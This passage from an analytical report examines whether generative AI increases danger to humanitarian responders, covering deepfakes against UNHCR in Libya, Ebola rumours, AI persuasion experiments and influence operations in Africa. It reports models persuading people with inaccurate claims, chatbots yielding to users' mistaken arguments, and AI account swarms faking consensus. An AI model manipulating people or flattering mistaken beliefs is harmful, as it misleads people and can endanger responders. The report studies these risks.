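The deepfakes became public knowledge on July 7, more than a month after the largest protest. UNHCR's *Hate speech and misinformation are creating real-world harm for displaced people* (2026) says the agency's staff in Libya had faced danger from deepfakes of its representative, online calls to share the GPS coordinates of staff addresses, and videos calling its Libyan employees traitors.

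UNHCR describes only the first of these as AI-made. It does not date the deepfakes, describe what the representative appears to say in them, estimate how many people watched them or explain how it established that they were fake. There is little reason to doubt that they were fake, since people know whether they have said something. It is less certain that generative AI made them, because people now use "deepfake" loosely for any doctored video.

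Neither of the other two threats required AI. A list of staff addresses may be more dangerous than any video. A foreign representative can usually leave the country, but the Libyan employees live among the people calling them traitors.

A photograph in Reuters' *UN blames online disinformation for protests outside Libya offices* (2026) shows a poster at the June 4 protest with the face of Karmen Sakhr, UNHCR's chief of mission, crossed out. Some protesters clearly blamed Sakhr personally. The deepfakes may have contributed to that, but the head of an unpopular agency is an obvious target anyway, and making the poster required only an ordinary photograph.

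UNHCR's adviser on information integrity, Gisella Lomax, told reporters that misinformation, hate speech and deepfakes were "inciting real-world harm", according to BSS/AFP's *Misinformation inciting harm to refugees* (2026). She said this at a summit about AI, where UNHCR was asking technology companies for help, so the agency had a reason to emphasize AI's part in the problem.

The protests would almost certainly have happened without the deepfakes. The settlement rumor had brought people onto the streets eight months earlier. The al-Sarraj residents complained about the number of migrants in their district, which they could judge for themselves, and a local council organized the June protest. Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026) says the authorities sparked the protests with incendiary rhetoric and mass detentions and expulsions of migrants, and it does not mention deepfakes. Tetteh blamed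 "deliberate misinformation" in June but did not mention AI.

Official rhetoric may also have made violence seem permitted, as hate radio may have done in Rwanda. Libyan officials shared the protesters' demand, but they also denied the rumor and sent police to guard the compound. People who heard mainly their support for the demand might reasonably have expected little punishment.

The deepfakes accompanied a political dispute that had other causes. They may have put one person in more danger or made that person's denials less believable. A copy of a deepfake from before May 14, or protesters' testimony that a video persuaded them to come, would be good evidence of a larger effect.

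### Other false content about responders

Céline Gounder, a doctor and journalist, collected false posts about Ebola in the first days of the 2026 epidemic. On May 17, an X user shared a photograph of health workers in protective suits boarding a ship and claimed that the outbreak was a movie set full of actors, citing a cameraman without a suit as proof. According to Gounder (2026), in *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours*, the picture appeared to show the evacuation of a cruise ship in Tenerife after a hantavirus outbreak. A TikTok account used the epidemic to sell a zinc and vitamin D supplement that nobody has tested in a clinical trial, and a chain email recommended baking soda dissolved in water.

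Gounder does not describe any of these as AI-made. The motive for many of them was money, which is just as much a motive for making generated content, and that is cheaper to produce. A community member in China told IFRC that after a disaster, people who had never been to the site fed old photographs into a chatbot, added some current text and produced fake images, because online views bring in money. Some people reused background photos from an earthquake in Nepal. This is one person's account, and IFRC does not say how common the practice was. In this account, the same people used both miscaptioned and synthetic pictures, so the two can be hard to separate.

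UNHCR says that harmful deepfakes of its staff and of refugees are a growing challenge worldwide, but it gives no numbers.

In the IFRC report's most direct example of a false claim leading to attacks on responders, the claim was a tweet with no picture. During protests in Kenya in 2024, an influencer tweeted that Red Cross vehicles were carrying politicians. People then attacked the vehicles, which disrupted first aid. In South Sudan, the problem was a genuine video. The commander of a militia allied with the government wore a South Sudan Red Cross jacket while describing operations on camera, and the recording went viral. Viewers could have wrongly concluded that the Red Cross was working with the militia.

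Cloned voice notes are the fakes least likely to turn up in collections like these. A voice note has no face, background or street sign to check, and it usually passes between people who know each other. If somebody had cloned a doctor's voice to spread a rumor in a Congolese town, outsiders might well never have heard of it. The shortage of examples is therefore weaker evidence of rarity for cloned voice notes than for fake public videos.

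### How much viral content is AI-made

In March 2026, Gregory estimated that AI-generated content had grown within a year from a small percentage of what fact-checkers deal with to potentially a majority in the current Middle East conflicts. Gregory handles these cases daily, but the estimate is one practitioner's impression rather than a count.

The clips that fact-checkers investigate differ from what people see on their phones. Suppose 10,000 clips circulate in a city and 100 of them are AI-made. If fact-checkers investigate the 150 that look most suspicious and find that 90 are AI-made, AI accounts for 60 percent of their work but 1 percent of the clips. Wars with a worldwide audience probably also attract more generated content than an epidemic in Ituri does, because more viewers mean more money.

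Other published figures are easy to misread as measures of AI. In a UNHCR survey, 93 percent of the staff who responded had witnessed misinformation, disinformation or hate speech that affected the agency's work, a category that covers handwritten leaflets as well as deepfakes. Gounder found 640 videos about Ebola on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube within 48 hours of the first confirmed reports, with over 68 million views in total. A separate search for phrases such as "ebola conspiracy" and "ebola cure" returned 50 videos with 2.6 million views. Such searches miss false videos that use ordinary words and pick up videos that debunk the claims. Neither count separates AI-made videos from the rest.

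WhatsApp is harder still to measure. Outsiders cannot read its encrypted chats, so researchers depend on users who agree to hand over their messages, and people who forward dangerous rumors may be less willing to. IFRC reports that people in the Rohingya camps also pass files directly between phones over Bluetooth. A clip that arrives this way has no view count or account name. A generated video could reach half a camp without leaving any public trace, but it is equally possible that almost no generated videos spread that far.

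### Whether people and software can tell

Gregory thinks that telling people to look harder at images is terrible advice. The visible glitches that used to expose generated pictures are disappearing fast, and telling people to spot them puts the blame on those who miss them. The advice could also make people overconfident, since someone who has learned to count fingers may trust any picture that shows the right number. He recommends checking the source and comparing the clip with other evidence, which also works on staged and miscaptioned footage.

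Detection software does better than guessing, but Gregory estimates that it is only about 85 to 90 percent accurate under the best conditions. Those conditions are a high-quality file, a major language such as English or Spanish, and no compression by a messaging service, which discards the fine detail that detectors rely on. A voice note in Hausa or Pashto forwarded through several WhatsApp groups meets none of them. For such a file, 85 to 90 percent should be read as an upper limit, and how far accuracy falls below it will depend on the language, the file and the detector.

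Even 90 percent can mislead people when most clips are genuine. Take 1,000 clips, of which 50 are AI-made, and a detector that is right nine times out of ten about both kinds:

| | AI-made clips | Genuine clips |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 950 |
| Flagged as AI-made | 45 | 95 |
| Passed as genuine | 5 | 855 |

If a detector correctly classifies 90% of both genuine and AI-made clips, and 50 of 1,000 clips are AI-made, it will flag 140 clips, of which 95, about two-thirds, are genuine. If half of the 1,000 clips were AI-made, it would flag 500 and be right about 450 of them. A flag is therefore much more reliable in a war with a lot of generated footage than in a town where nearly all the videos are real. An aid worker checking a single suspicious clip can't easily tell which situation applies.

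Some errors come from harmless editing. Gregory describes people who use AI to sharpen a genuine image, hoping to make it easier to understand. A detector then flags the image, and others use the result to dismiss what the image shows. Many people now ask chatbots such as X's Grok whether a picture is real, but Gregory considers their answers fundamentally flawed.

He advises organizations to publish how confident they are and to fill the gap with reporting. Geo Fact Check did much the same in its two investigations, although neither clip was AI-made. A reporter in the region confirmed where the Mirpur footage came from, and officials identified the children in Khyber. Such reporting takes time and requires people in the area, and the Tshopo killings came only about three days after the first church video.

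### Calling genuine footage fake

Generated media can also do harm by giving people a reason to reject what is real. CDAC Network calls this the liar's dividend: as people learn that fakes exist, public figures can more easily dismiss genuine evidence against them.

CDAC's example is the school in Iran. After the strike, people dismissed genuine images of the aftermath as fake. A viewer who had learned that the earlier, AI-generated image was false might reasonably have doubted the next ones. CDAC does not identify who rejected the images, so it is unclear how many were lying to protect those responsible and how many were honestly confused. Both groups make it harder to establish what happened, but only the first exploits the doubt that fakes create.

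A third of the cases that reach WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a team that examines disputed footage, involve someone denying a real event. People send the team footage that is already in dispute, so the proportion among all videos must be far smaller. Gregory's example of outright denial is the floods in Valencia, Spain, where people claimed that evidence of the events was AI-generated. The doubt can also start innocently. Someone makes an AI meme of a protest, others share it as a real picture, and when it turns out to be generated, some viewers conclude that the protest never happened.

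This kind of denial does not depend on AI. The X user who called the Ebola outbreak a movie set was rejecting a genuine photograph, citing a cameraman's clothes. Generated video gives deniers a better argument, because software can now produce such a scene. This argument may have little effect on people who were already certain and more on neighbors who were still making up their minds.

This is a problem for responders who use video to prove what they do. A burial team could film each body going into the coffin, with the family's permission, to answer a rumor like the one about the empty coffin in Bunia. A few years ago, someone who rejected the film would have had to say that the team had hired an actor or used another body. Now they can just say it was made with AI, and nobody in the cemetery can disprove that on the spot. A relative who watched from a safe distance and is willing to tell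 the neighbors may be more convincing than the film.

In Libya, if UNHCR's representative records a message denying that the agency settles migrants, viewers who have seen the deepfakes have a reason to doubt it too. Those who already believe the rumor can dismiss the denial as fake and keep believing the deepfakes.

Footage can also serve as evidence after an attack, and BBC Verify relied on it to confirm attacks on the Ebola response. But a suspect who appears in such a video, or an official who wants to deny the attack, can now claim that AI generated it. Prosecutors and researchers may then need witnesses who are willing to name the people who killed their colleagues, even though the video was supposed to make their testimony unnecessary.

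## Automated persuasion: chatbots, written messages and networks of false accounts

Many of the rumors that led to attacks spread by word of mouth, without pictures or recordings. Generative AI produces text even more cheaply than video. Someone spreading a false story about responders could use it to write thousands of versions of a message, hold a private conversation with each listener, or run many accounts that pose as community members who all agree. Researchers have studied the conversations in detail, but there is much less evidence on the other two uses. Most of the experiments ask people in rich countries about politics.

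### Messages written in bulk

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about chatbots, but it also provides the clearest measurement of how much a single AI-written message persuades. Some British adults read a 200-word political argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, while others discussed the issue with the model. Everyone rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than the written messages, a gap of roughly three points, which implies that the messages alone moved readers by about seven points.

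People can probably write messages as persuasive as AI's. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarizes *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled seven studies and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. The main advantage of AI for bulk messages is therefore the price. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment that detected no loss of credibility.

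The amount of text probably matters less for a rumor than for a propaganda campaign. The rumor in Tshopo was one short claim, and neighbors repeated it without being paid. A campaign that has to fill dozens of news sites gains much more from software that can write continuously.

AI models perform worse in African languages than in English on knowledge, reasoning and writing tasks, according to Schroeder and colleagues, and the gap varies a lot between languages. Fulani speakers, for example, would notice a clumsily worded message, so propagandists may need a local person's help to write in these languages. But the software that platforms use to find hate speech and false claims also works less well in these languages, so the propaganda may face weaker checks than it would in English.

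### One-to-one conversations

Most of the 76,977 participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues talked with one of 19 AI models, which were instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, averaged across setups, shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

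The researchers varied the instructions, the training and the information the model had about the participant. Telling a model to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less. Extra training that rewarded persuasive replies raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about six points to about nine, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. This matters for misuse because a company can close a user's account but cannot take back a model the user has downloaded.

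The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, though, because one model told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models probably make more errors when they have to produce many facts quickly.

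*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. It also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years.

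The AI's advantage came from speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were bad at noticing errors, and their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

An earlier experiment suggested that personal information makes AI much more persuasive. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.7 percent higher than with a human opponent. If 50 of 100 people would have moved toward a human opponent, about 65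 would have moved toward GPT-4 with the information, with a plausible range of 56 to 72. Without it, GPT-4's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

The much larger 2025 study found that personal information added only about 0.4 points. It tested three ways of using the information, and none added more than one point. Its estimate is more reliable than that of the earlier experiment, which had only 150 debates in each condition.

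None of these experiments tested a rumor about responders. The closest is *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which had 3,996 American participants. In conversation, the AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. A correction afterward reversed the increase. The conversations had little effect on what people were willing to post, which matters because a rumor grows only if people repeat it.

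Researchers have studied AI persuasion less in health than in politics, and much of the health research has tested helpful uses, such as whether AI can write good messages in favor of vaccination. They have reason not to test messages against vaccination, since a participant might then refuse a vaccine. The experiments also show little about the places where crowds attack responders, because the participants were mostly British or American adults on survey sites, reading and typing in English. The results don't indicate how persuasive a chatbot arguing in Swahili or Pashto would be to a farmer who shares a phone with his brother.

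### What the numbers mean for 100 people

An average shift of 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100 could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 13 people in 100 changed sides.

The 2026 comparison with expert humans also counted people who changed sides. Of every 100 who opposed a position at the start, 48 supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 after talking with a human persuader. Some of the 48 may have moved only from 45 to 55 on the scale, and a few would have crossed the middle anyway.

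Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the average effect of a single conversation with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. A conversation with AI led about 13 more people in every 100 to sign in one experiment, and about 20 more in the other.

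### False accounts that appear to agree

False accounts can persuade people without arguing with them. If fifty accounts all say the burial team steals organs, a reader may think everybody in the area believes it.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that "swarms" of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could join online communities, imitate how members behave and fabricate a consensus with little supervision. Their warning is based on what the technology makes possible, not on measurements of what it has done.

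In their 2026 article on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct a set of invented characters, each with its own identity. At the third, AI agents adjust their messages to the reactions they get, and at the fourth, agents revise the campaign's goals. The researchers found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which AI produces messages in volume and people supply local knowledge, accounts and credibility.

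Experiments on manufactured agreement are small. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 British and American participants joined a group chat with three AI agents, which either all opposed them, split, or changed sides over time. The researchers tracked the participants' opinions and confidence over four rounds. Even a large shift in such a chat would be a change in stated opinion among people with little at stake.

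Testing AI persuasion on people who don't know they are in an experiment raises ethical problems. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes the tactics of AI accounts that researchers ran on Reddit without telling users. The researchers discontinued the experiment, and critics called it unethical.

### AI propaganda in Africa

Several sides in Mali's war now use AI for propaganda. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report, describes a study by the Timbuktu Institute, a research center in Dakar. Supporters of a Tuareg independence movement invented a fighter called Azzghim, and many people shared posts about his supposed attacks on Russia's forces in Mali. JNIM, the local branch of al-Qaeda, has mostly used AI to make posters. Africa Corps, the Russian force that supports the government, has used AI on a much larger scale to make fake videos and social media comments. Some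 of the content the institute identified had nearly five million views.

The institute's director, Bakary Sambe, is more worried about what JNIM could do next. He forecasts that automatic translation could let it recruit in about 15 of the region's languages, and that dubbed voices could reach people who cannot read. The study describes JNIM's use of AI so far as limited.

Some of the pro-government material attacks human rights organizations, and Africa Corps has claimed that France and Ukraine armed the fighters who attacked its troops in April 2026. Such a story could endanger an aid worker whom people take for a French agent. Similar suspicion led M23 rebels to kill the nurse in North Kivu. But the report on Mali does not link any of the AI content to an attack on a responder.

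AI companies have also found campaigns about African politics among their own users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to RFI's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, one operation spread 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of the Congo through some 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 invented accounts on X amplified the articles. Anthropic traced the operation to a marketing agency based in France but could not identify the agency's clients. The articles generally supported the Congolese government on its tensions with Rwanda and on mining deals. RFI's summary does not mention Ebola.

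RFI also names Kenya, Mali, Sudan and the Central African Republic, where Anthropic describes a Russian operation. Some users in the report were building mass surveillance systems rather than spreading propaganda. Libya is not on RFI's list, so the campaign against UNHCR remains a case with reported deepfakes but no documented AI-run accounts. WDBO, a US radio station, summarizes cases in which groups created hundreds of accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people and promoted the same political view over a week.

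OpenAI banned a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles and posts for Facebook pages posing as news outlets in countries including Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that one page had about 3,000 followers and three new ones had almost none. The user had more success with real news sites, some of which published articles under the name of Dr. Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a Norwegian doctorate. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. One of these articles accused Crisis Action, a British nonprofit, of stirring up protests in South Africa.

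The accusation against Crisis Action is the closest the OpenAI report comes to a false story about an organization like those that employ responders. It reached readers through a newspaper rather than a swarm of false accounts. OpenAI found a similar pattern in Argentina, where each false account was instructed to post 20 times a day. Typical posts drew fewer than ten reactions, and the operation did better at getting articles into regional news outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that also relied on invented journalists and a think tank.

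Governments also use the technology on their own citizens. Schroeder and colleagues describe AI-generated images, songs and synthetic voices that promote Ethiopia's claim to a Red Sea port. Former officials shared some of this material. The paper also cites a report on a pro-government network in Rwanda.

States, armed groups and hired firms ran most of these operations, mainly out of interest in wars, minerals and alliances. This pattern may partly reflect who gets caught. A company can see only what people do with its own models, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases. Ten messages in a town's WhatsApp groups might be enough to start a dangerous rumor, but someone who wrote them with a downloaded model would not appear in any of these reports.

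### Asking a chatbot about an outbreak

A chatbot can also start a rumor even when nobody is trying to deceive people. Health workers had a vaccine for the 2018–20 epidemic in eastern Congo but have no approved one for the current epidemic. If a chatbot confuses the two epidemics and tells a mother in Bunia that a vaccine exists, she may conclude that the team at her door is keeping it from her.

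Chatbots do fairly well on well-known false claims. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots about falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

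A new local rumor is harder for a chatbot to check than the claims that governments spread, many of which fact-checkers have already written about. A chatbot that searched the web for the Tshopo illness on the day before the killings could well have found the church videos and no official denial.

Two other findings suggest chatbots may be poor at calming someone who is already frightened. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the more conversational a chatbot is, the more people trust it, even when it is badly wrong. *Study* (University of Arizona) describes tests of seven models that gave way when users pressed them with mistaken arguments. A man who is sure the treatment center kills its patients might, if he keeps arguing, get a chatbot to agree with him.

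There is little published evidence on how accurately chatbots answer questions in Lingala, Swahili, Hausa or Pashto about an outbreak. Chatbots generally perform worse in African languages than in English, so these answers are probably worse too, but that gap does not show how much worse they are or whether the errors are dangerous. A fluent answer about a vaccine that does not exist, for example, would do more harm than a garbled sentence about handwashing.

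Many people in these places cannot use a chatbot. Schroeder and colleagues cite an International Telecommunication Union estimate that 36 percent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. Someone without a phone could still hear a chatbot's answer from a relative in the city, who might not mention where it came from.

### From a changed opinion to an attack

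The experiments measure what happens when paid participants agree to discuss public policy with a stranger for several minutes. But a few angry people gathered in one place can attack responders, even if they hold no considered opinion and most of the town disagrees with them.

The petition study is the most relevant to incitement because it measured actions. In it, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a type of conversation changed people's opinions and how many people it led to sign. Filling the conversation with facts worked well for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not support the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who already did.

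This is not reassuring for responders, because someone who wants a crowd to attack a burial team only has to get people who are already suspicious of the team to act, without winning over those who trust it. The conversations were best at getting sympathizers to act, and in much of eastern Congo many people are already suspicious.

But signing a petition is easy, legal and respectable, while attacking a nurse can lead to prison or injury, and most people find it horrifying. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether their results extend to actions with higher stakes. A method that gets 20 more people in 100 to sign a petition may not get any of them to commit violence, and testing this directly would be unethical.

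In a simulation reported in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one set of AI agents tried to make another set more extreme. The targeted agents' support for violent protest fell at first, but after about ten exchanges it was slightly higher than in the control group. This is weak evidence about people, because AI agents have no neighbors and no fear of the police.

A persuasive effect that wears off after a month still lasts long enough to endanger aid and health workers. In Tshopo and Peshawar, the rumors did their damage within days or hours. The fading is much more reassuring about elections, because a voter has to stay persuaded until polling day.

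A better reason for doubt is that people are hard to reach. Tadepalli argues that AI is superhumanly persuasive in studies but that there is still no evidence of it persuading people outside them, although any political campaign or intelligence agency could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that turning this ability into real influence may be hard. Few people will debate a stranger for ten minutes unless they are paid, and fewer still will do it in a village with a poor signal when a relative has just died.

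Simon also separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The rumors in the documented cases gave people very little to inspect. Viewers in Tshopo, for example, believed a pastor and a taxi driver on a stage without being given a list of checkable claims. The experiments found that AI's strength is producing a lot of information quickly, but these rumors did not depend on that.

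Faking agreement therefore looks more dangerous than arguing. False accounts that make an attack seem popular might bring some people closer to joining a crowd without changing their beliefs, as the slogans in the Indian hashtag study may have done. This is an inference, since none of the experiments measured whether false accounts make anyone more willing to join a crowd. Most of the documented networks also had few readers.

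False accounts also cannot add people to a crowd in the street. One could have planted the accusation in Bafwasende days earlier, but the young men who attacked the nurse could see who was with them.

The more plausible danger is that local people pick up a planted story and repeat it. Schroeder and colleagues point out that online claims in much of Africa reach most people through radio, teachers, religious leaders and word of mouth, and that clues to their artificial origin can disappear on the way. In a WhatsApp group of 60 neighbors who mostly know one another, a message from an unfamiliar number supporting an accusation may persuade few people. If a pastor reads the same accusation on a fake news site, believes it and repeats it, the congregation hears it from someone they trust.

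## Does generative AI raise the risk? The argument step by step

A pastor who repeats a planted story is one example of how generative AI could endanger responders. The broader case for alarm rests on five premises:

1. Making a convincing falsehood used to be hard enough to hold some people back.
2. Generative AI makes it much easier.
3. More falsehoods, or better ones, therefore reach people where responders are at risk, and those people believe them.
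4. Some crowds then attack that would otherwise have stayed peaceful.
5. People who correct falsehoods gain less from the technology than people who spread them.

Organizations that employ or support responders make parts of this argument. UNHCR said in July 2026 that generative AI compounds the effects of misinformation and hate speech "at scale". IFRC expects it to "supercharge harmful information", with cloned voices and deepfakes that spread faster than anyone can check them. Africa CDC partly blames cheap AI for the public's mistrust of medicine.

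The main objection comes from Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), who argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand, attention and trust limit the influence of misinformation, so a larger supply changes little.

### Whether lying was ever hard

The people behind the best-documented falsehoods about responders did not need much skill or money. In Peshawar they used a phone and some cooperative children, and in Tshopo they used a church stage. In Kenya, people attacked Red Cross vehicles after a single tweet. In one video, of a kind anyone with a phone could record, a woman who said she was in Congo declared, "There is no Ebola here." It drew more than 41,000 likes on X, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Misinformation Stalls DRC Response* (2026).

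Simon, Altay and Mercier add that liars could already use Photoshop to make fake pictures look real, but often did not. They suggest that a polished look may conflict with other aims, such as seeming authentic. For example, a shaky clip from a schoolyard can be more believable than a well-lit one.

Impersonation is the exception, because it used to be difficult. Africa Check exposed a generated video in which a well-known health expert seemed to criticize Covid-19 vaccines, according to allAfrica's *Deepfake Alert*. The Department of Health and a news anchor both had to deny it. Amref Health Africa, a medical charity, has warned of deepfakes in which its officials seem to promote fake health products, according to Owuor's *Amref Health Africa warns of AI deepfake scams impersonating officials*. The motive was fraud, and the warning does not mention violence, but a customer who loses money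 this way may be less willing to open the door to Amref's real staff.

### How much easier it has become

Few dispute that generative AI makes content cheap to produce. IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia University, describes content produced at close to zero cost and in nearly unlimited quantity. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voices of invented characters, although nobody has tested those models in a real campaign.

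The savings matter most to people with few resources. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes minds. They predict larger effects where it removes limits on what "lower-capacity actors" can produce, and where governments control how the technology develops. A small militia that could never afford a video team is one such actor. A dismissed driver who wants revenge on a vaccination campaign gains little from AI, because he could already spread a story by talking to his neighbors.

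### Demand, attention and trust

Simon, Altay and Mercier reason that extra misinformation spreads only if it is scarce or people want more than they can find, and they see no evidence of either. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, while a small group seeks out a lot of it because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

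That last finding fits eastern Congo well. Many of the online conversations that the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance followed presented Ebola as a way for officials to attract funding or get rich, according to WHO Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026). In Kenya, people argued about isolation centers and alleged agreements with the United States. Samson Gerson, a father of seven in Bunia, told the Associated Press that the hospital did not separate Ebola patients from people with the flu, and that "we deduce it is about money". He also said he would rather die than take a vaccine (Kabumba and Adetayo, *As Ebola spreads in Congo*, 2026). He based his conclusion about money on how the hospital treated patients, and a generated video would have added little to it.

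The second limit is people's attention. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote, and concluded that AI did not have the large effects people had predicted. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of reaching and persuading voters by any means. Across 40 field experiments in US general elections, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. In another study, 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

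The third is trust. People tend to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly, but Simon and Altay cite research in which this effect disappeared when people did not trust the source. An unknown account could therefore repeat an accusation many times and persuade few people.

### Why a frightened town may differ from an election

The skeptics limit their claims. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies and that they cannot rule out larger harm, or larger benefits, elsewhere. Simon and Altay write only about elections in broadly democratic systems. They accept that generated content could have more influence where few messages circulate, and that a flood of it would be worrying where there is "significant uncertainty about who to trust". Both descriptions fit Ituri in May 2026, when Ebola had spread unnoticed for weeks before the government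 announced it.

Part of their argument is that people already see far more reliable news than misinformation. They calculate that AI would therefore have to improve misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as reliable content for misinformation to gain more overall. For example, if a reader sees 50 reliable items for every misleading one, and AI makes each item slightly more convincing, the total gain for reliable content is 50 times as large.

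The advantage shrinks where reliable items are scarcer. In Insecurity Insight's sample of comments on Ebola posts, about 35 percent contained a harmful or misleading narrative, or roughly one for every two other comments, and many of the others were probably not reliable information either. Comments are only part of what people hear, so the ratio of reliable to misleading items in a Congolese town is unknown, but it may be far below 20 to one.

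Simon and Altay also stress that people are not gullible. In a meta-analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, people were very good at spotting false news and erred mostly by doubting true news. This is reassuring about elections but much less so about Ebola, because the quarter of adults in Beni and Butembo who did not believe that the 2018 outbreak was real were doubting something true.

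An election also differs from a panic because most voters have held their political loyalties for years, and a campaign has to overcome them. A father in Peshawar had no settled opinion on whether that morning's drops had expired, and he had to act within minutes. Studies that find almost no effect on votes may therefore be weak evidence about people in his position.

Journalists and fact-checkers are also less able to step in. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in Ethiopia and Mali, where pressure and trouble reaching reliable sources could steer fact-checkers away from politically sensitive claims. In a survey of Malian journalists and other media professionals, about 68 percent worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security and justice. So a false story about soldiers escorting a vaccination team might go unanswered.

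None of this explains why AI-generated falsehoods would do better than those people make up themselves, a question Simon and Altay put to anyone whose argument relies on the shortage of news. Limited internet access also weakens the argument. Radio was the most widely used news source across the 38 African countries that the survey group Afrobarometer covered in 2024 and 2025, and many of the villages with the least reliable news also have the fewest smartphones. The worry applies best to places such as Bunia or Kisangani, where many people have phones but a correction may take days.

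### A head start of 100 minutes

Easier production might matter most for how fast rumors spread. A calculation gives a sense of the scale, but its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how fast any of these rumors spread.

Suppose ten people know a rumor and the number doubles every 30 minutes. After four hours, or eight doublings, 2,560 people know it. If someone uses generated messages to plant the rumor with 100 people at the start, they save about 100 minutes, because growing from 10 to 100 people takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. Starting with 1,000 people saves about 200 minutes. Each further 100 minutes requires planting the rumor with ten times as many people, which is a lot of work for a person typing but little for software.

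In Peshawar, a 100-minute head start could have mattered, because the panic grew within hours and the health minister denied the story that same night. More parents would have set out before he spoke, and more people might have joined the crowd at the clinic. The difference might still have been small, because few people believed his denial.

In Tshopo, the governor's office issued its denial at least four days after the first church video, a delay more than 50 times as long as the head start. Planting would help a slower rumor more. If the number of people who know it doubles every 12 hours, starting with 100 people saves about 40 hours, which is still less than half the delay. The crowds in Tshopo killed the survey team without any such help.

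Doubling cannot continue for long in a town of 3,000, because after eight hours more than 655,000 people would have heard the rumor. As the rumor spreads, people increasingly tell it to neighbors who already know. Under the standard equation for this kind of slowing growth, about 1,400 of the 3,000 people would know after four hours if ten people started the rumor, and about 2,700 would know if 100 did. After eight hours, nearly everybody would know in both cases. Real growth would slow sooner, because friends belong to the same WhatsApp groups and people sleep.

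The calculation also assumes, contrary to the skeptics' point about trust, that people are as likely to repeat a planted message as one from a friend. If only one in ten people repeats a message from a stranger, planting it with 100 people leads only ten to pass it on, and the head start disappears.

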